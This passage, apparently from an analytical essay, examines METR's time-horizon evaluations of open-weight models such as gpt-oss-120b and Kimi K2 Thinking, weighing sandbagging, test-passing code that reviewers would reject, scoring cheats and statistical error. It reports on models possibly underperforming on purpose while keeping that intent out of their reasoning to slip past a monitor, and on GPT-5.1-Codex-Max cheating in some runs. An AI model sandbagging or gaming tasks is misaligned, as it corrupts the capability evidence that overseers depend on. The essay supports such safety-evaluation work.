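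By November 2025, METR had a partial check for sandbagging. It examined 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts that included the model's reasoning. A monitor built on GPT-5 screened 51 of them and flagged seven, all false alarms. METR's staff read the other 30 and found no sandbagging. In an earlier test on artificial examples, the same kind of monitor had detected 79% of the sandbagging.

It missed about one example in five, and a real sandbagger might be harder to catch than an artificial one, particularly if it left its intentions out of its written reasoning. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these assurances, and it had no contact with DeepSeek to get similar ones.

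Sandbagging is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results. R1 would have had to recognise the tests and underperform by a consistent amount across 76 tasks, while also scoring only modestly better than V3 on DeepSeek's own tests of bug-fixing and code editing. R1 sometimes invents the output of a command, so it is unlikely to have managed that. METR also knew of no case of an AI agent in ordinary use trying to hide its general programming ability. Anyone can still check for sandbagging by running R1 or gpt-oss-120b and reading the whole chain of thought.

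### Why the scores may be too high

Other errors make models look more capable than they are, which makes a negative finding more reliable. The largest such error METR has measured comes from automatic scoring. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues that the maintainers of two large open-source projects had resolved in 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

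METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to be added to the project as it stood. Four had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had not caught. METR estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed to do the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was almost the same as Kimi K2 Thinking's, so Kimi might do about as badly on work like this.

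The sample was tiny and METR's own staff were the judges, so METR repeated the exercise on a larger scale. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, without being told which were which. The AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled up the AI results, and a model with 34% acceptance would count as 50%.

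After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automatic score. They would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

If the same 24-point gap applied to gpt-oss-120b on METR's tasks, a 50% pass rate would become 26% acceptance. On the model's fitted curve, that drop corresponds to about two doublings of task length, so its horizon for acceptable work would fall from 45 minutes to about 11. This is only an illustration, because the gap comes from a different benchmark. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting would probably fix many of the complaints.

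The gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer is some reassurance about AI research automation, but much less about rogue replication. Poorly documented code causes problems in an AI company's shared codebase, where other engineers must maintain it, but a program that breaks into a server or copies a model's weights only has to work.

METR's tasks also overstate models' ability to carry out rogue replication, because METR made some tasks, such as setting up a web server, much cleaner than their real equivalents.

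R1's score also leaves out the 3% or so of runs that timed out. If all of them had counted as failures, spread evenly over the tasks, a 50% success rate would have been 48.5%. With a slope of 0.6, that shortens the horizon by about 7%, or a little over two minutes. METR also dropped runs because of server errors but didn't report how many, so their effect is unknown.

Cheating can have a greater effect. When METR re-scored 14 runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated, about 4% of the runs it checked, the model's time horizon fell from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR looked only briefly at R1's runs and could have missed a few successes achieved by cheating, in which case R1's already modest result is too high.

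Faulty tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed seven tasks because of faults in the tasks, such as ambiguous instructions. Excluding them lengthened its estimated time horizon by 28 percent, but this figure is biased upwards because METR looked for faults only among the model's failures.

### Sampling error and the choice of curve

METR's time horizons also have a large statistical uncertainty, which METR estimates by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to that sample and repeats the whole procedure many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction.

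Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and it is greatest for long tasks. When METR doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). But METR only estimated the human times for most of those tasks, so part of the improved precision depends on those estimates being right. In January 2026, one of the original paper's lead authors wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours (METR had published 4 hours 49 minutes).

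The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the best-fitting curve much flatter. As a test, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

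METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for every model, which suggests that estimating separate slopes mostly adds noise. The gap between the slopes of 0.52 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.61 for Kimi K2 Thinking may therefore reflect chance as much as any difference between the models.

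The human completion times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Most of these problems are smaller for the open models of 2025. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to the choice of curve because the model is at the edge of the task suite. METR found that noise in the human times made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. For gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, the choice of tasks is the main statistical uncertainty.

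A factor of two is also small compared with the gap between gpt-oss-120b's time horizon and the 20 hours that METR considers still too low for catastrophic risk. That gap was 4.7 doublings. If the 95% interval extends one doubling each way, one standard error is about half a doubling, so the gap was about nine standard errors. The tails of the distribution are unlikely to be well behaved enough to convert this into a probability, but sampling error alone can't plausibly explain a gap of that size.

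### The 14-task critique

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, objected that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons mostly fell during 2025. Solving one or two more of these tasks could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Investors and forecasters were drawing conclusions about the pace of AI from this small set.

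The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model passed about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes in the original paper because it failed every task of two to four hours. There were only six of those longer tasks, mostly from hacking competitions, and the author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its models on hacking for safety reasons.

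The task topics were also public, so a developer could train on similar material and raise its score without making its model more useful in general. The author pointed out that DeepSeek or Kimi's developer could do this too. The author got roughly the same exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, without knowing which tasks it solved, and suspected that the trend was partly a product of the logistic formula.

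METR staff answered in the comments. One, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale and still found exponential growth. He attributed this to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another reader assumed no particular curve and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The author accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter much.

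They also argued about whether the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for models. Across all the tasks, human time explained 83% of the variation in average success. Without the tasks that take people seconds, it explained 51%. METR replied that this share falls when the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, even if longer tasks were harder. With or without the shortest tasks, success fell by between 7 and 8 percentage points each time length doubled.

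One of the original paper's lead authors agreed that the shortage of tasks was near the top of his own list of limitations, and METR enlarged the suite the following month. He argues that the important results were the long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months, and the date it implies for month-long tasks. Estimates ranging from seconds to hours can establish a trend even if each one is rough.

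This is a good defence of the trend but is less help in judging one model, which depends on its individual number. *How to game the METR plot* is a stronger objection to comparisons between open and closed models than to the view that the open ones were weak. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5 were between one and four hours, a range with few tasks, while every open model in METR's tests was below an hour. A few different tasks could have changed the measured lag by months, but would have had less effect on the finding that Kimi K2 Thinking succeeds about half the time on one-hour tasks. If a developer had trained on similar tasks, its model would have looked stronger than it was, which is an error on the safe side.

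A second forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, also criticised the wide intervals and the lack of long tasks. It originally claimed that METR had never tested Claude Code or Codex, but now corrects that error.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A negative finding about a closed model only has to hold for a limited time. METR's judgment on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months, and METR could reassess after that. When METR's new suite lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent, OpenAI could still have added safeguards. If a similar discovery revealed a danger in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not remove it, because the model's weights are public.

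A negative finding for an open model also has to hold against tools and training methods that don't exist yet, which changes the hypothetical example. Suppose the 5% of models that are dangerous consists of 2% that are dangerous as released and 3% that become dangerous only after someone improves them. The test still catches 70% of the first group, but it can't catch any of the second, because those models aren't yet dangerous when tested. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 6 that are already dangerous, 30 that will become so, and 931 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model is or will become dangerous is 36 in 967, or 3.7%, instead of 1.6%.

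A better test on release day can't get that figure below about 3%. The figure can go lower only if the tester tries to retrain the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking, or if the model is so weak that no likely improvement would make it dangerous.

For the open models of 2025, the second is the stronger argument. The effects measured above can be combined to show how much improvement the margin could absorb, starting from gpt-oss-120b's 45 minutes:

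| Source of doubt | Lengthens the horizon by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky choice of tasks | 1.7 | Upper end of the interval, scaled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's |
| Better scaffold | 1.5 | Largest difference in pass rate, 8 points |
| Faulty tasks | 1.3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without seven faulty tasks |
| Retraining | 2.4 | GPT-4o to o1-preview |
| All four together | 8 | Product |

This gives a horizon of about six hours. The figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every error made the score too low and ignores all the reasons why the score may be too high. It also adds a gain from reasoning that OpenAI had already built into gpt-oss-120b. Even so, someone would have to lengthen the horizon more than threefold to reach 20 hours. Confidence that the model was not dangerous when OpenAI released it should be high, mostly because of the size of this margin rather than the thoroughness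 of METR's testing.

The table can't account for a technique that nobody has thought of yet. This is less of a worry because people who discover one would probably apply it to newer weights. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, whose horizon on METR's original scale was perhaps four hours. Someone looking for a dangerous model would have little reason to spend money improving gpt-oss-120b, except that it fits on a single graphics card, which could matter for replication.

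This answer works for each release only because of the releases after it. It gives no reason to think the newest open model is safe, and it is close to the release-by-release comparison that Wallace and colleagues warned against.

The margin also shrinks with each generation. The same factor of eight takes Kimi K2 Thinking from 58 minutes to under eight hours. It takes DeepSeek V4 Pro, if it matches GPT-5, from 2.3 hours to about 18, and GLM-5.2 from about four hours to more than 30, past the 20-hour level that METR was willing to call too low. The DeepSeek and GLM horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and passing 20 hours would not by itself make a model dangerous. But a few days of elicitation without retraining would no longer be enough to support a negative finding for a model that strong.
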